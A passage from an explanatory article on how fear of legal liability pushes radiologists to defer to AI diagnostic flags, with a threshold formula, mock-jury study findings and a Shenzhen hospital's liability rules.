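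Overruling the AI should look worse when it was plainly right, as it was about the missed bleed. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the mock-jury study, describes the risk from a radiologist's point of view: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Evidence of the disagreement may be easy to find, because some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

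This fear can turn advice into something close to an instruction. As before, a doctor who considers only the patient should act on a flag when the risk of disease, *p*, is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*), where *M* is the harm of a missed case and *F* that of a false alarm. If overruling a correct flag would also cost the doctor *L*, in legal trouble and worry, the doctor will act whenever

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M* + *L*)

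If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 5% for a doctor with no fear of legal consequences. If *L* is 80 times *F*, the threshold falls to 1%, and the doctor will overrule the software only when at least 99% sure that it is wrong. Suppose 100 flagged patients each have a 3% risk. A doctor with the 1% threshold orders more tests for all of them, which catches three cases and causes 97 false alarms. Missing those three cases would have done only as much harm as 57 false alarms, so the patients as a group are worse off with the tests. Baird makes the same point about unnecessary scans and tests, which patients have to go through and everyone pays for.

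Legal pressure also affects doctors when the software finds nothing. In earlier research by the same team, mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if the AI had missed it too. A doctor therefore has less legal reason to look twice at a scan the software has cleared, which could encourage errors of omission.

*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a Shenzhen hospital's written rules, under which a clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm. If the AI and the clinician are both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review how to share liability. An unsure clinician is therefore safer agreeing with the AI. The rules also make developers liable for proven design flaws, which is clearer than the position in many hospitals.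 *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review with a US focus, finds the duties of clinicians, hospitals and vendors all poorly specified.

Telling jurors how often the software is wrong may reduce the pressure on clinicians to follow it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports two experiments, with 652 and 682 participants, in which people judged a radiologist less harshly for disagreeing with the AI if they knew its error rates. A juror who hears only that the AI found a bleed may think the radiologist ignored an obvious warning, but might be more understanding after learning that six in seven of the software's flags are false. Hospitals would need to measure those rates on their own patients and keep the results. They could also promise to support clinicians who record a sound reason for overruling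 the software, even if the software later proves right.
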